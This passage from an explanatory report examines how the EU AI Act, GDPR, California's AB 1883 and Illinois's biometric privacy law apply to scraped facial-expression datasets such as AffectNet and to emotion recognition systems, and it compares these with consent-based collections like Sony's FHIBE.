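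The ban applies to systems and their uses, so it does not stop a university from distributing AffectNet or training a model on it for research. It does prohibit some of the uses developers most often propose, such as software that shows a teacher which pupils look bored. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Does the ban on face scraping apply?

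The Act also bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras. Collecting the results of searches for "furious young lady" is untargeted, since the researchers are not looking for particular women. But the ban may not cover expression datasets, because facial recognition means identifying a person and these datasets contain no identities.

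The Commission's guidelines provide some support for each side. Identification does not have to be the database's only purpose; it is enough that the database can be used for facial recognition. In principle, someone could use AffectNet this way by turning each face into a numerical code and comparing a new photograph with all of them. But the guidelines do not cover scraping to train models that generate fictitious faces, because those models do not recognise real people. The same reasoning applies to a model that only outputs "angry" or "happy".

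The ban therefore probably does not cover expression datasets as researchers now use them. It would be much more likely to apply to a company that scraped faces for expression training and then made them searchable by identity.

### Rules for other uses of emotion recognition

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal in the EU but counts as "high-risk" under Annex III of the Act. The main duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

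According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one of the standards, on quality management.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the delay did not affect the bans or the transparency duties that began on 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses a permitted emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it, a duty also described in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act.

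The most important duty for scraped datasets concerns training data. Developers of high-risk systems will have to document the source of their data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They will also have to check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and ensure that it is sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. FER2013 has no record of its sources, and AffectNet's annotators often disagreed on the labels. A developer could still try to show that AffectNet is good enough for a particular purpose, but would need evidence that its makers never collected.

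A company that lawfully puts a system on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A product trained on AffectNet and launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, and the bans apply to both old and new systems.

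### Data protection

A recognisable photograph of a person is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even without a name. A European laboratory that downloads AffectNet therefore needs a legal basis for storing and using the faces, whether or not the GDPR applied to the American team that collected them. Consent is only one possible basis. The GDPR also exempts researchers from informing each person if that would take a disproportionate effort, and allows them to refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the research.

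The GDPR has stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Ordinary photographs do not automatically fall into this category, and neither does the data processed by an expression model that cannot tell one person from another. The AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require unique identification, so the data such a model processes can count as biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

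Data that reveal racial or ethnic origin are also a special category. A label such as "Black" or "Middle Eastern" attached to a recognisable face probably qualifies, even if software predicted it. This makes it difficult to check a dataset for bias, because the check requires the information that the law restricts.

The July 2026 regulation makes such checks easier. Previously, the AI Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this to developers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and is allowed only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. Developers must also keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Under this article, a company could estimate the race of every face in its training set and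 publish a table of totals, but could not release the label for each face.

The AI Act separately bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data to deduce their race, among other traits. Labelling or filtering a "lawfully acquired" biometric dataset is exempt. Whether a scraped dataset was lawfully acquired depends partly on the GDPR, so a legal flaw in how the pictures were collected could also affect later attempts to audit them.

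### California's ban on reading workers' emotions

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists it among the signed bills, and Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported the signing at the time. Santiago's *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (2026) was out of date when it described the bill on 2 October as still waiting for a signature.

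According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect data from employees' nervous systems. A surveillance tool can be almost anything that collects information about employees, except a person watching them directly.

The first versions of California's AB 1883 went much further than the final one, restricting facial recognition and analysis of how people walk, and barring employers from inferring traits such as religion or disability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of the April version, described workplace surveillance as an old practice that affordable technology had made much more intrusive. *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that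 employers feared the bill would cover ordinary security cameras and systems that detect tired drivers. Lawmakers narrowed it, and the Assembly passed the final version by 56 votes to 8.

| | EU AI Act | California AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Setting | Work and education | Work |
| Job applicants | Covered, according to the Commission | Apparently not covered |
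| Type of data | Biometric data, according to the Commission | Any data an AI surveillance tool collects |
| Exceptions | Medical or safety reasons | Safety; some federally regulated aviation, space and defence work |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 per violation |

California's AB 1883 seems to prohibit a program that guesses from an employee's emails whether she is angry. The EU ban, as the Commission interprets it, would not apply because the program uses no biometric data. However, AB 1883 covers fewer people than the EU ban. It defines an employee as someone the employer employs, so it would apparently still allow an AI system that rates job applicants' enthusiasm in video interviews.

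The safety exception is badly worded. The law does not prohibit a tool used "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that an employer may read emotions for safety reasons, for example to spot an angry worker who might become violent, which would leave a large gap in the ban. It could also mean that safety tools are allowed only when they do not read emotions. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* takes the second view, but a court may have to decide.

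The size of the penalties is also uncertain, because the law does not define what counts as one violation. A company that monitors 200 employees would owe up to $100,000 if each employee counted once, and up to $25 million if each counted again on every one of 250 working days. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Lawmakers removed an earlier provision for lawsuits by employees, but the final text still mentions employees among those who may recover a penalty. Rosanes quotes a lawyer who thinks another California statute may let employees bring claims on the state's behalf.

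### Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written permission before they collect certain biometric identifiers, including a "scan of hand or face geometry". It does not mention emotions. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, but since a 2024 amendment they cannot count every scan of the same person as a separate violation.

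Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act exempts photographs, but courts have allowed claims over face measurements taken from them. In a 2024 case against Meta, a federal appeals court held that the law does not cover face data that cannot identify anyone. Under that ruling, the landmark points that expression software places around the eyes and mouth are covered only if they can identify someone. Expression systems are therefore safest under this law when they keep no record that could match a face to a person.

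### What companies have withdrawn and what they still offer

Some companies gave up emotion recognition before any law required it. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, because they added little information beyond the applicants' words.

In June 2022, Microsoft closed the emotion feature of its Face service to new customers and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. The company cited privacy, the lack of agreement on what an emotion is, and doubts about whether the results held across regions and groups. It also withdrew estimates of gender, age and smiling, going further than the EU's definition of emotion recognition, which does not cover smile detection. But Microsoft kept the technology for Seeing AI, an app that describes surroundings to blind people.

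Amazon kept emotion labels in its Rekognition service, with a warning in the documentation that they describe a face's appearance and not the person's internal state. The warning is accurate, but a customer who buys the service to measure shoppers' satisfaction has little reason to heed it.

The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reported in August that patent records showed Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta were among the companies interested in data on workers' emotions. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patents are not evidence that such products exist. Academic toolkits are easier to check, and those built on AffectNet are still available to anyone who wants to add an emotion score to an application.

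### Collecting faces with consent

Sony's FHIBE (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*) is an example of a varied collection of faces gathered with consent. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony paid the participants, told them how it would use the pictures, and lets them withdraw at any time. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody has to guess these from a face.

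FHIBE can't replace AffectNet because it has no emotion labels. Sony also intends it for testing systems for bias, and its terms largely rule out ordinary training.

The main objection to requiring consent is that it limits the size of datasets. FHIBE, which was collected with consent, has about 5.2 images per person. At that rate, matching the 287,651 expression-labelled images in AffectNet's training set would take about 55,000 people. If recruiting and paying each person cost $50 (an invented figure), the total would be about $2.8 million before staff costs. A large company could afford that, but few university laboratories could.

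Requiring consent may also reduce the variety in a dataset. People who volunteer for a study differ from people who don't, and hardly anyone would submit a picture of themselves at a funeral. People who know that researchers will study their faces may also control their expressions more than usual. Scraped datasets have a similar weakness, though, because people choose which pictures to publish.

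Some projects have collected less controlled expressions with consent. For AM-FED, McDuff, el Kaliouby and colleagues (2013) recorded people through their own webcams as they watched advertisements at home. The public dataset has only 242 videos, but the lighting and backgrounds vary, and the viewers reported whether they liked what they saw. The study of emotional experience in North America, Europe and Japan also combined recordings with participants' own reports, on a much larger scale. Asking for consent made these reports possible because it put researchers in contact with the participants. Using generated faces avoids the need for new photographs but cannot provide such reports.

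Test sets are the most practical place to start collecting images with consent. AffectNet's validation set has 4,000 images. At FHIBE's ratio of images to participants, a set that size would need about 770 people, fewer than half as many as Sony recruited. Finding 500 spontaneous expressions of disgust or contempt would probably take many more recordings. But even a smaller set would let developers compare a model's output with what participants reported feeling, and those participants would have agreed to the comparison and could later withdraw.
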